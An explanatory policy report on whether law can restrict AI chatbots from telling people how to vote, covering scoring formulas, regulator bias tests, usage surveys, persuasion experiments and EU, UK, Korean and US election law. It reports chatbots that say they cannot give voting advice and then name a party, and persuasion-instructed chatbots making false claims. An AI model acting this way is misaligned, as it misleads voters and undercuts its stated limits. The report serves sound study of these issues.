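# Laws on AI Voting Advice: Whether and How Chatbots Can Be Restricted from Telling People How to Vote

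## What machine-generated voting advice is and who gives it

Voting advice tells a particular voter which party or candidate to choose, or which ones fit that voter best. Friends, newspapers and canvassers have long given it, and online questionnaires have done so since the late 1990s. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, voters have also been able to ask a chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers did not design them as election tools, and some have tried to keep them away from the subject. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly." *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) quotes that line and reports that the models tested usually named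 a party when pressed.

In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice, the first detailed rule of its kind. Anyone writing or applying a similar rule needs to know what chatbots produce, because "advice" covers a wide range of answers.

### A scale of answers

The table runs from plain information to advocacy. The examples are invented and concern a city election with three parties: Harbour, Orchard and Lantern.

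| Kind of answer | Invented example |
|---|---|
| How to vote | "Polling stations open at 7:30. Bring a passport or identity card." |
| What a party proposes | "Harbour wants to build a tram line to the port." |
| Comparison of parties | "Harbour and Orchard want the tram line. Lantern would spend the money on buses." |
| Ranking | "The most detailed transport plan is Harbour's, followed by Orchard's and then Lantern's." |
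| Match to the user's views | "From what you have told me, Orchard is closest to you." |
| Outright recommendation | "Vote for Orchard." |
| Persuasion towards a side chosen by someone else | From a chatbot that Lantern's campaign has instructed to win votes: "Before you settle on Orchard, think about what its taxes would cost you. Lantern is the safer choice." |

A match and an outright recommendation are both voting advice. A ranking is voting advice if it orders the parties by their fit with the voter, but not if it orders them by their standing in the polls. Persuasion differs from the others because it serves the persuader's aim rather than the voter's. It doesn't have to include a recommendation, since a comparison can persuade by leaving out one party's best policies.

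Real conversations move along this scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter, a self-described liberal Democrat, who asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic options in the mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. It then advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman, because the voter wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. This advice was tactical and had little to do with whose policies suited the voter better.

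An answer that includes a disclaimer can still be voting advice. Erikson (2026) observes in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give voting advice but then suggest a party or candidate.

### How a questionnaire computes a match

Voting advice applications (VAAs) are an older tool than chatbots for advising voters. They use a fixed formula to compare a voter's answers to a questionnaire with recorded party positions. The Dutch VAA StemWijzer appeared in 1989 as a booklet or diskette and went online in 1998. According to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, 9.1 million people used it in the 2023 parliamentary election.

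Before StemWijzer opens to voters, its editors draft 60 to 70 statements and send them to the parties, which agree, disagree or stay neutral and explain why. ProDemos, the non-partisan foundation that runs StemWijzer, checks those positions against the election platforms and raises any inconsistencies with the parties. The editors then keep 30 statements, prioritizing those on which the parties clearly differ. ProDemos (2025) stresses that people make and check the whole tool and that it contains no AI.

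StemWijzer gives a party one point for every answer identical to the voter's, or two if the voter has marked the statement as important. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat also gives points for partial agreement. According to *Rechenmodell* (2022), published by the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, an identical answer earns two points, a neutral position paired with a "yes" or "no" earns one, and opposite answers earn none. Statements marked as important count double, and skipped statements are not counted. The result is the party's points as a percentage of the maximum it could have scored.

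Take one voter and five statements, and suppose that the voter marks the third as important:

| Statement | Voter | Harbour | Orchard | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tram line to the port | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| Make parking in the centre free | disagree | disagree | neutral | disagree |
| Raise property tax to pay for youth centres (important) | agree | disagree | agree | neutral |
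| Let shops open every Sunday | disagree | disagree | neutral | agree |
| Plant trees on the market square | agree | agree | neutral | agree |
| **StemWijzer's rule, out of 6 points** | | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| **Wahl-O-Mat's rule, out of 12 points** | | **8 (67%)** | **9 (75%)** | **6 (50%)** |

Harbour wins under the Dutch rule because four of its answers match the voter's. Under the German rule, Orchard beats Harbour by getting four points on the tax question and one for each of its three neutral positions, while Harbour gets nothing on the issue the voter cares about most. Neither result is a mistake, because the two rules define closeness to a party differently.

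Other tools use finer scales. Smartvote (2026), a Swiss VAA, assigns 100 to "yes," 75 to "rather yes," 25 to "rather no" and 0 to "no." It adds up the differences between the voter's and candidate's answers and divides the sum by the largest possible distance. In its example, the voter answers "yes" four times and the candidate gives each of the four answers once. The differences are 0, 25, 75 and 100, which total 200 out of a possible 400, so the two agree by 50%. Counting only identical answers would give 25%. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) cites research on Smartvote data in which seemingly small choices about questions, distance measures and weights substantially changed the recommendations.

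A voting advice application (VAA) is not truly neutral, and its makers have real influence over the outcome, but they use it openly. The same answers always give the same result, and a party that feels unfairly treated can redo the calculation.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

The language model behind a chatbot writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how probable every possible next fragment is, given the conversation so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A party's name is generated in the same way as any other word. The model normally has no table of checked party positions and no scoring rule.

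Training shapes those probabilities. The model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and its developers then adjust its behaviour, partly using human ratings. Atkinson and Saproza call the effect of these adjustments on a party recommendation "all but impossible to trace." Training also stops at a certain date, so campaign promises made after that date are missing unless the chatbot looks them up.

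Many chatbots can fill that gap by searching the web, which opens another route of influence. The software adds the pages it finds to the conversation, and the model uses them to write its answer, so the answer depends a good deal on which pages exist and how easily software can read them. XYZ.pl's *When chatbots become political advisers* describes a study at the Open University of Catalonia that put more than 1,200 queries to popular chatbots, including whom to vote for if one worries about unemployment. Spain's governing party, the PSOE, was the most recommended party on every platform. The article attributes this to the party's websites, which had question-and-answer sections and tables that its rivals' sites mostly lacked. That explanation is plausible, but a leaning in the training data could produce the same pattern, and comparing websites afterwards cannot show which was the cause.

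A chatbot's advice also depends on what the user tells it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot declined to tell Johnson how to vote but offered to "investigate candidates according to criteria you choose." Johnson said he usually votes Republican, never votes for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement, and leans left on immigration, and the rest of the advice depended on that description. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving the voter "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Some chatbots also carry over details from earlier conversations, so a remark made weeks ago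 can affect the answer.

Finally, the advice depends partly on chance, because the software usually draws the next fragment of text at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers in two fresh conversations. If a model gives one party a 60% chance and another 40%, two identical voters may well get different advice. One screenshot is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot generally behaves.

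Chatbots' voting advice is not necessarily arbitrary. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and required it to name a party for each voter. In just under 70% of cases, its choice matched that of a conventional distance formula based on experts' estimates of party positions. In the other cases, the voter could not check the chatbot's answer by redoing a calculation.

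### How many people ask

Surveys on this subject ask about quite different things, and the differences tend to vanish when other writers repeat the numbers.

The Dutch figure of one in ten comes from AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025). AlgoSoc, a consortium of five Dutch universities, surveyed 1,220 members of a standing panel before the parliamentary election of October 2025. About 10% thought it likely that they would ask an AI chatbot for advice, 13% were unsure and 77% thought it unlikely. The share who thought it likely was 17.2% among those aged 18 to 34, 8.4% among those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% among those aged 55 and over. The question was about intentions, and it covered advice on "political candidates, parties, or election issues," which is broader than whom to vote for. AlgoSoc's extrapolation to 1.8 million citizens looks too high, because it seems to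 take a tenth of the whole population of about 18 million, including children. A tenth of the adults would be nearer 1.5 million.

The main source for the United Kingdom is *How AI is shaping elections*, by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, a survey of 2,137 adults that appeared around the local elections of May 2026. It found that 4.5% said they had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for in an upcoming election, and 14.1% were open to doing so in future. XYZ.pl later described the 4.5% as people who had "directly asked a chatbot whom they should vote for" in the local elections, which is more than the respondents said. A larger group, 20.3%, used chatbots to find political information of some kind. The paper compares this with 9% in July 2024, a figure from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), which surveyed 2,499 eligible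 voters in the four days after the general election. The samples differ, so the doubling is a reasonable guess rather than a measured trend.

The newest American numbers come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted between October 12 and 18, 2026. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% were using chatbots for information about the midterms. Of that group, 40% had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. That is about 3% of all adults, or some eight million people. The 40% figure is based on 427 respondents and has a margin of error of 5.7 points. Its wording could also cover people who only wanted tips on comparing candidates.

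*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, summarises a May 2026 poll by the firm Change Research in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. That is nearly twice the share that Pew found doing so in October. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 American adults, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, so some of those who do it may not admit it to a pollster.

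The evidence suggests that about 3% to 5% of adults in Britain and the United States have let a chatbot help them decide how to vote. That is a small share compared with StemWijzer's audience, but it could matter in a close race if the advice favors one side. It is less clear whether chatbots reach the voters whom questionnaires miss. Atkinson and Saproza expect them to, since VAA users are mostly young, highly educated and interested in politics. Chatbot users in the Dutch and American surveys are also young, though Yousefi and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups.

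### Whom a law could address

The provider is the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. It has the most control over the answers, because it trains the model, writes the standing instructions and decides when the chatbot searches the web. When NPR asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson pointed to a page where the company commits to monitoring bias and keeping ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral."

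Other companies build on a provider's model. A newspaper, for example, might rent access to a model and offer its readers an election assistant. The newspaper writes the assistant's instructions and picks its sources, but it usually has little say over how the provider trained the model. Individuals can build tools too. Some of the voters NPR interviewed had used chatbots to create tools that help other people look up their ballots.

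Campaigns mostly try to influence chatbots by publishing web pages that the chatbots will pick up. Advertising may give them a more direct method. Erikson notes that OpenAI is testing adverts in ChatGPT and warns that chatbots could start suggesting sponsored political content. A campaign that runs its own chatbot, with instructions to win votes, is also a builder.

The user asks the chatbot how to vote and tells it their political views. It would be odd for a rule meant to protect voters to penalise them for asking, but a user who posts the chatbot's recommendation to thousands of followers has become a publisher.

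Four branches of law are relevant to these actors. Electoral law aims to keep voting free and the contest between candidates fair, mainly by regulating campaigns, their funding and spending, and how voting is conducted. Consumer law protects consumers from traders who mislead or pressure them. Platform law, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, imposes duties on online services regarding the content they carry and, for the largest services, the risks they create for society. AI product law, such as the EU's AI Act, sets requirements for AI systems both before and after they reach the market.

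## Establishing the harm: what tests show about the advice and its influence

A restriction on voting advice has to address a specific harm, and "chatbots are biased" is too vague to be one. At least four separate things can go wrong. A chatbot can get facts wrong, such as the polling date or a party's promises. It can match voters with parties that don't suit them. Its mismatches can consistently favor the same parties, which wrongs those parties' rivals as well as the voters. And its answers can change how people vote.

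Tests in a handful of countries have found that chatbots give wrong facts, match voters poorly with parties and favour particular parties. That this advice changes votes is only inferred. Good experiments show that chatbots can move voters, but those chatbots were instructed to persuade, and no one appears to have measured what happens when a voter simply asks for advice. A rule that corrects one of these harms may leave the others in place, since a chatbot with perfect facts can still favour one party.

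### Wrong facts

Factual errors are the easiest harm to prove, because anyone can look up the right answer. The day before the US midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. These failings need separate treatment. A wrong polling date can stop people from voting, which a poor recommendation cannot do, but a ban on recommendations would not correct the date.

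In February 2026, shortly before Dutch municipal elections, local media reported that AI-generated voting aids in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen were showing voters parties that did not exist and raising issues the councils had no power over. Most of the reports concerned a site called keus.nl, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a briefing note for the Dutch interior minister. The site's creator took it offline, with a notice that it had been an interesting experiment but still had too many flaws.

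In an answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the minister adds that keus.nl ran on Claude and asserts that answers from such models remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. One failed site can't support a claim that broad. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, describe a more careful tool, Wahl.Chat, which researchers launched before Germany's election of February 2025. It relies on party manifestos and, when it finds no answer there, tells the user that the party did not address the point. Michel Schimpf, one of its makers, concedes that a determined user can still nudge it towards biased answers, though this is a smaller defect than inventing a party.

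General chatbots also misjudge real parties. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier research in which language models struggled to reproduce German parties' positions, as measured by the parties' own answers to Wahl-O-Mat. Users are unlikely to notice such errors, and any match based on one is unreliable.

### The Dutch regulator's test of four chatbots

The fullest official test of matching comes from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which also coordinates the country's supervision of AI. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, it compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with two VAAs, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

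Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how the researchers tested the chatbots. They used statements from the two VAAs to construct voter profiles, each with answers that fitted a particular party. They gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the top three parties, and checked whether the advice matched the party behind each profile. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

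Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56% of cases the chatbots' top choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. D66, the SP, the VVD and the PvdD came first much less often. The CDA, the BBB, the SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

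Fifteen parties held seats at the time, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). If each of them supplied the same number of profiles, a perfect adviser would put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in about 13% of cases (2 ÷ 15). The chatbots did so in 56%, more than four times as often.

The AP calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect." The chatbots matched the progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and most of the conservative ones with the PVV, and almost never recommended parties in the middle. Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Euronews that a language model may pick whichever party looks like a safe choice at that end of the spectrum, and may fail to distinguish parties with similar views. Fame can't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively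 little media coverage, surprisingly often.

The study's main strength is that it builds voter profiles from party positions. When a profile is a copy of one party's answers, any sensible formula would put that party first, so a chatbot that almost never does so is matching badly. With other profiles, a chatbot that departs from StemWijzer or Kieskompas hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because two reasonable formulas can disagree about which party is closest to a voter.

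The percentages can't be applied to real users. The AP used as many profiles for small parties as for large ones, although large parties have more voters, so the 56% is not the share of Dutch chatbot users who were told "PVV" or "GroenLinks-PvdA." Real users also seldom type out their positions on a full questionnaire. They mention rents or asylum and leave the rest open, which could make the match worse, or they answer the chatbot's follow-up questions, which could improve it. Because the AP asked for a top three, its results show little about how often a chatbot would refuse to answer a plain "who should I vote for?", although the AP reports that providers' measures against voting advice often failed. The AP also tested the models of autumn 2025, which the providers have since replaced.

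A test of this kind also cannot show why a chatbot gives a voter a particular answer. The researchers saw only the chatbots' inputs and outputs, and the AP stresses that nobody outside the companies can work out the cause.

Some supporting evidence comes from Denmark, where a brief by researchers at a national AI centre found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for (summarised in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, 2026).

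### Local parties in the municipal elections

The AP ran a second study before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026. On 12 March, NL Times reported the regulator's warning that chatbots ignore local parties. Many Dutch municipalities have such parties, which run in only one town and often win a significant share of the vote. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on the blog of the encrypted email company Beeble, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot named a specific local party in fewer than 1% of their recommendations. A company blog is a weak source for this figure, but the figure is consistent with the regulator's headline finding.

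Chatbots probably omit local parties because a party that exists in only one town leaves little text for a model to learn from, while national parties are written about widely. The omission need not be intentional, and it doesn't favor the left or the right, so an audit that looked only for political leaning would miss it. Yet for a local party, it may be the most damaging result in either study. It also harms voters whose best match is a local party, because nothing in the answer shows them that the party is missing.

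### Comparisons with a voting advice formula

The Dutch profiles were artificial. Atkinson and Saproza instead used the answers of real people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, and so could compare Gemini's advice both with a formula and with the vote each person had cast. The voters had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes, immigration and climate, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. For every party, the formula multiplies the gap on each issue by its importance and adds up the results:

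distance = sum of (importance × gap between voter and party)

The party with the smallest total distance is the best match. For example, a voter might stand at 9 on immigration, 4 on taxes and 6 on climate, and rate the importance of these issues 5, 2 and 3. If Harbour stands at 10, 5 and 8, its distance is 5 + 2 + 6 = 13. If Orchard stands at 7, 4 and 6, its distance is 10 + 0 + 0 = 10. Orchard is the better match, even though Harbour is closer on immigration, the issue that matters most to this voter.

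For just over half of the sample, Gemini recommended a party that was, by this measure, a closer match than the voter's actual choice. It recommended the same party for just over a third and a worse match for about 12%. The average gain was about what a voter would get from a party 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance.

That result makes the chatbot look better than it should, because any adviser that sticks to the three issues will compare well with voters who did not. People choose parties for many other reasons, such as a leader's competence or a coalition they want to prevent, and the measure counts every such vote as one that could be improved. Atkinson and Saproza accept this and call the comparison an initial test.

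Their comparison with the formula is stricter. Gemini missed the best match in just under a third of cases, and its errors favored the far-right AfD. It told 29% of the sample to vote for the AfD, while the formula chose the party for about 19%, a difference of more than 500 people. Gemini recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to 2%, compared with 5% for the formula, and it hardly ever recommended the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left-right scale.

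Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, which are also on the right. On the left, Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the voters whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. Gemini usually chose the wrong party on the correct side of politics, much as the four chatbots did in the Netherlands. The German centre parties did better than the Dutch ones, though, because Gemini recommended the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens about as often as the formula did.

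Whether these results show favour to the AfD is debatable. The party's heavy media coverage may have given it too large a place in the training data, which would be a distortion. But Gemini may also have rated the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts did, and experts can be wrong. Or it may have recommended the party with the strongest position on the voter's side of an issue rather than the party with the closest position, which is how some political scientists think real voters choose. For a regulator, the safer finding is that the advice departs from a published standard in a consistent direction and that the cause is unknown.

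The direction of chatbots' political lean may not be stable. In an older study that Atkinson and Saproza discuss, GPT-3.5 predicted how Germans had voted in 2017 and overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke. Predicting a vote is a different task from advising on one, but the contrast is a reason not to base a law on the assumption that chatbots lean one particular way. In the Spanish test, every platform most often recommended yet another party, the governing PSOE.

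A test in Brazil looks more favourable to the chatbots. In mid-2026 the campaign group Ekō put 25 questions to four chatbots using three voter profiles. ITS Rio and FGV also ran tests there. Most of the recommendations in Ekō's test followed the profile, so the chatbots gave advice without pushing everyone towards the same candidate. This is consistent with the Dutch findings. Three profiles can show whether advice roughly matches a voter's political camp, which it mostly did in the Netherlands and Germany too, but detecting recommendations for the wrong party within that camp takes many more profiles.

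Advice that follows the user's profile may still not suit the user. If someone mentions being a churchgoer or a trade unionist, the chatbot may recommend the party that such people usually support instead of the one whose policies that person would prefer. Atkinson and Saproza avoided this problem by giving Gemini only opinions on issues, but real users don't limit themselves to those.

### Influence on votes

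Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) quotes Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, as saying that voters risked being steered to parties that don't fit their preferences and that this "directly impacts" the integrity of free and fair elections. The AP's study supports her point that the advice may not fit voters' preferences, but it did not measure whether anyone followed the advice, so it does not show an effect on elections.

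The best evidence that chatbots can change political attitudes comes from two papers published on 4 December 2025. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political video advert. The chatbot for Donald Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

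The chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence rather than psychological tricks, but some of the claims were false. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was a much larger study, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It measured opinions on those issues, not support for candidates. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the effect by up to 51%, and changing the instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive version shifted people who initially disagreed by roughly 25 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, between 36%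 and 42% of the initial effect remained.

All of those chatbots had instructions to persuade the participant. The experiments are therefore direct evidence about chatbots that campaigns run for their own benefit, and a legislator could cite them to justify restricting such systems. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a voter asks ChatGPT which party fits them. An ordinary chatbot has no candidate to promote and tends to name a party on the user's own side of politics, so its answer may do little to change the user's preference.

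Chatbots could also influence voters more than the experiments suggest. The participants hadn't asked anyone to change their minds, whereas a person who asks a chatbot how to vote is often undecided and wants an answer. Naming a party could be enough to decide that person's vote, even if an hour of argument would not persuade a committed opponent. This is plausible, but it remains a guess until researchers randomly give undecided voters access to an ordinary chatbot and then ask how they voted.

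A rough calculation shows how much biased advice could change a party's vote. Suppose that 4% of voters ask a chatbot for advice, which is in line with the surveys in Britain and the United States, and that half of them follow it, which is an invented figure. Suppose also that the advice favours one party by 10 percentage points more than a fair match would, which is close to Gemini's excess for the AfD. That party would then gain 0.2% of the total vote (0.04 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.002).

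An effect of 0.2% would not change the outcome of most elections. But in February 2025 the BSW, which Gemini hardly ever recommended in the later test, missed the 5% threshold for seats in the German parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes out of almost 50 million, or about 0.02%. There is no evidence that chatbots caused the shortfall, but it shows that an effect too small for any survey to detect could still change who sits in a parliament.

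Election results so far show no sign of a larger effect. Eight days after the AP's warning, D66 won the most votes in the Dutch election, and the CDA rose from 5 seats to 18. The chatbots had seldom put D66 first and almost never chosen the CDA.

### What voters may gain

There is also a serious case that the advice helps people. Learning what the parties stand for takes hours, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so many people sensibly don't bother, which political scientists call rational ignorance. Atkinson and Saproza point to studies showing that less informed voters agree less with the parties they choose than better informed voters do. A tool that needs only the voter's opinions could narrow that gap.

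VAAs already do this, but mostly for people who follow politics anyway. In the German study, the voters VAAs tend to miss stood to gain the most from Gemini. The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Nobody in the study received the advice, so these figures estimate what following it would have done, and they cover only three issues. They don't show that uninterested voters would ask a chatbot for advice or give it a usable account of their views.

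Chatbots can also answer where no questionnaire exists. The Los Angeles voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer first photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined at first but helped when the voter asked more specific questions. In many of those contests, a voter without a chatbot would probably guess, pick a familiar surname or leave the choice blank. A fair account of the harm has to compare the chatbot's advice with those alternatives, not with an ideal voting advice application.

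Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Euronews that people who meet unfamiliar concepts in Wahl-O-Mat click at random, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms. Participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy the chatbot that Zhu's team tested and to feel better informed afterwards. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a trial with 331 users before the 2024 European Parliament election in Germany. The users found the chatbot intuitive and liked its simple language. According to IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, future chatbots will probably adjust to each user's language level.

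*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports British experiments that support the claim in its title. At least under test conditions, people who use a chatbot seem to become better informed about politics, rather than only feeling so, and to learn no less than they would from a search engine.

Most of these benefits come from explanation, which a narrow rule could still allow. Zhu thinks users "should be asking about parties as opposed to receiving recommendations." Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains the terms in Dutch election statements using only answers written by researchers. The AP accepts that chatbots can make election information more accessible, and wants them to refuse only when the user asks for voting advice.

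The gain in the German study, by contrast, comes from the recommendation itself. Someone with little interest in politics may never read a balanced comparison of seven parties, however clear it is. If a ban works, that person loses more than a well-informed voter who could manage without the advice.

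## Checking whether electoral law already covers the advice

Suppose a voter describes their views to a chatbot and it answers, "On what you told me, vote for Orchard." Election law may already regulate this kind of answer, which is worth checking before anyone drafts a new rule. The existing laws deal with advertising, campaign money, lies and, more recently, faked video. The answer meets some of the conditions in nearly all of these laws but rarely meets every condition in any one, usually because no sponsor paid for the message or no person intended its effect.

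### Political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has one of the broadest definitions of political advertising. It covers preparing, placing, promoting, publishing or disseminating a message by any means. The message must normally be paid for, produced through "in-house activities" or part of an advertising campaign. It must also either come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or lawmaking.

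No political actor is behind the Orchard answer, so the second condition depends on the words "liable and designed." The answer is plainly liable to influence a vote, but it is harder to say whether anyone designed it to do so. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)731*, had only "liable to influence," which would have covered far more. Under the final text, authorities must consider the message's content, sponsor, language, context, means of distribution, audience and objective. According to the recitals, the design should be evident from such factors, and the message's impact alone cannot establish the link to voting, so proof that chatbots change votes would not be enough.

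A provider will argue that it designed a system to answer all kinds of questions and that nobody designed this particular message. An authority could reply that the message tells a voter how to vote during a campaign, and that a provider who knows about such answers and permits them has made a design choice. The provider's argument seems stronger for a general chatbot than for a product marketed as a voting adviser.

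Payment is another obstacle. Some users pay a subscription, but it covers the chatbot as a whole. The European Union's rules are written for adverts that have a sponsor, who normally pays for the advert and at whose request or on whose behalf it is prepared. A literal reading of "at whose request" would make voters the sponsors of the advice they ask for, which can't be the intended meaning.

A company that deliberately promoted a party through its own chatbot might be carrying out in-house activities, which need no outside payment. However, the recitals apply only the chapter on targeting with personal data to such activities, so the company would not have to label its answers. That chapter sharply restricts the use of data about political opinions. Voting advice uses the voter's opinions to find a match, so treating ordinary advice as in-house advertising could come close to prohibiting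 it, even though the definition was written for adverts.

The Regulation also exempts opinions expressed in a personal capacity and content under editorial responsibility, unless a third party pays for them. A newspaper's election assistant might qualify if editors are responsible for its output. A general chatbot fits neither exemption well. Simon objected in *We Need More Clarity on the Definition of Political Advertisement* that the Regulation's definition of political advertising was vague enough to cover advocacy and civic discussion by campaign groups. The Commission published its guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the Regulation applied in full.

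If Orchard pays the provider to include its name, the same sentence becomes political advertising. The European Union lists sponsored search results and promotion in rankings as forms of such advertising. The provider would then have to label the answer as a political advert, name the sponsor and the election, and state whether it had used targeting. It would also have to supply a notice that includes how much the sponsor paid, and keep it for seven years. In the three months before an election, it could not accept most sponsors from outside the EU.

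Erikson notes that major platforms responded to the Regulation by refusing all political adverts in the EU. If chatbot providers do the same, parties will have a reason to use less direct methods. A party can pay a consultant to write web pages that chatbots are likely to pick up. Such pages may have helped the PSOE in the Spanish test. The consultant is probably providing a political advertising service, but nobody has paid the chatbot's provider, so the recommendation reaches the voter without a label.

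South Korea restricts paid placement more severely. Article 82-7 of its *Public Official Election Act* allows candidates to place campaign adverts on the websites of internet news organisations and bans all other internet advertising for election campaigns. On that wording, a candidate could not buy a chatbot recommendation, even a labelled one.

British law mainly requires campaigners to identify themselves. Under the Elections Act 2022, digital campaign material must carry an imprint giving the name and address of its promoter and of anyone the promoter is publishing it for. A paid advert needs an imprint, whoever is behind it, if its main purpose is to win or reduce support for a party or candidate. Unpaid material needs one only if it comes from a party, a candidate, a recognised campaign group or a similar political body. The Orchard answer needs no imprint under either rule, because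 nobody paid for it and the provider is not a campaigner. It is also doubtful whether a reply to one person counts as material published to the public.

A party's own chatbot is more likely to need an imprint, but the imprint would only show voters whose chatbot they were using. It would not make the chatbot's claims about rival parties more accurate.

### Campaign finance

Campaign finance law can cover help other than advertising, because it counts non-cash gifts to candidates. A chatbot that steers millions of voters towards one party could be a very valuable gift. ZDNet Korea's *미국 중간선거, AI에 물었더니…그록 92% 공화당, GPT 97% 민주당 선택* (2026) describes a study, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell, in which researchers asked AI models to recommend candidates in the US midterms. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT recommended Democrats in 97%.

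US federal law defines a contribution as something of value given "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election, and an expenditure in much the same way. A corporation may not contribute to a candidate, but since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, it has been free to spend its own money telling people how to vote, as long as it doesn't coordinate with a campaign and reports the spending where the law requires it. This reporting duty applies to messages that expressly advocate for or against an identified candidate. "Vote for" followed by a name clearly qualifies, but "She is closest to your views" might not.

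The purpose is hard to prove. Republican committees once complained that Gmail's spam filter caught far more of their emails than of the Democrats', and that this amounted to an illegal corporate contribution. The Federal Election Commission dismissed the complaint in 2023 because it accepted that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. In 2021 it had dismissed, for the same reason, a complaint about Twitter blocking links to a newspaper story on Hunter Biden. Under this approach, a figure of 92% or 97% would not be enough either. A complainant would need something like an internal instruction to favour one side, and a request from the campaign would further strengthen the case.

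Interpreting the percentages also requires knowing how the testers described the voter. If they described someone with conservative views, a chatbot that always recommended the Republican might simply be matching the candidate to those views. A one-sided result is more suspicious if the testers didn't describe the voter's views, though it could come from the training data rather than from a decision by the company.

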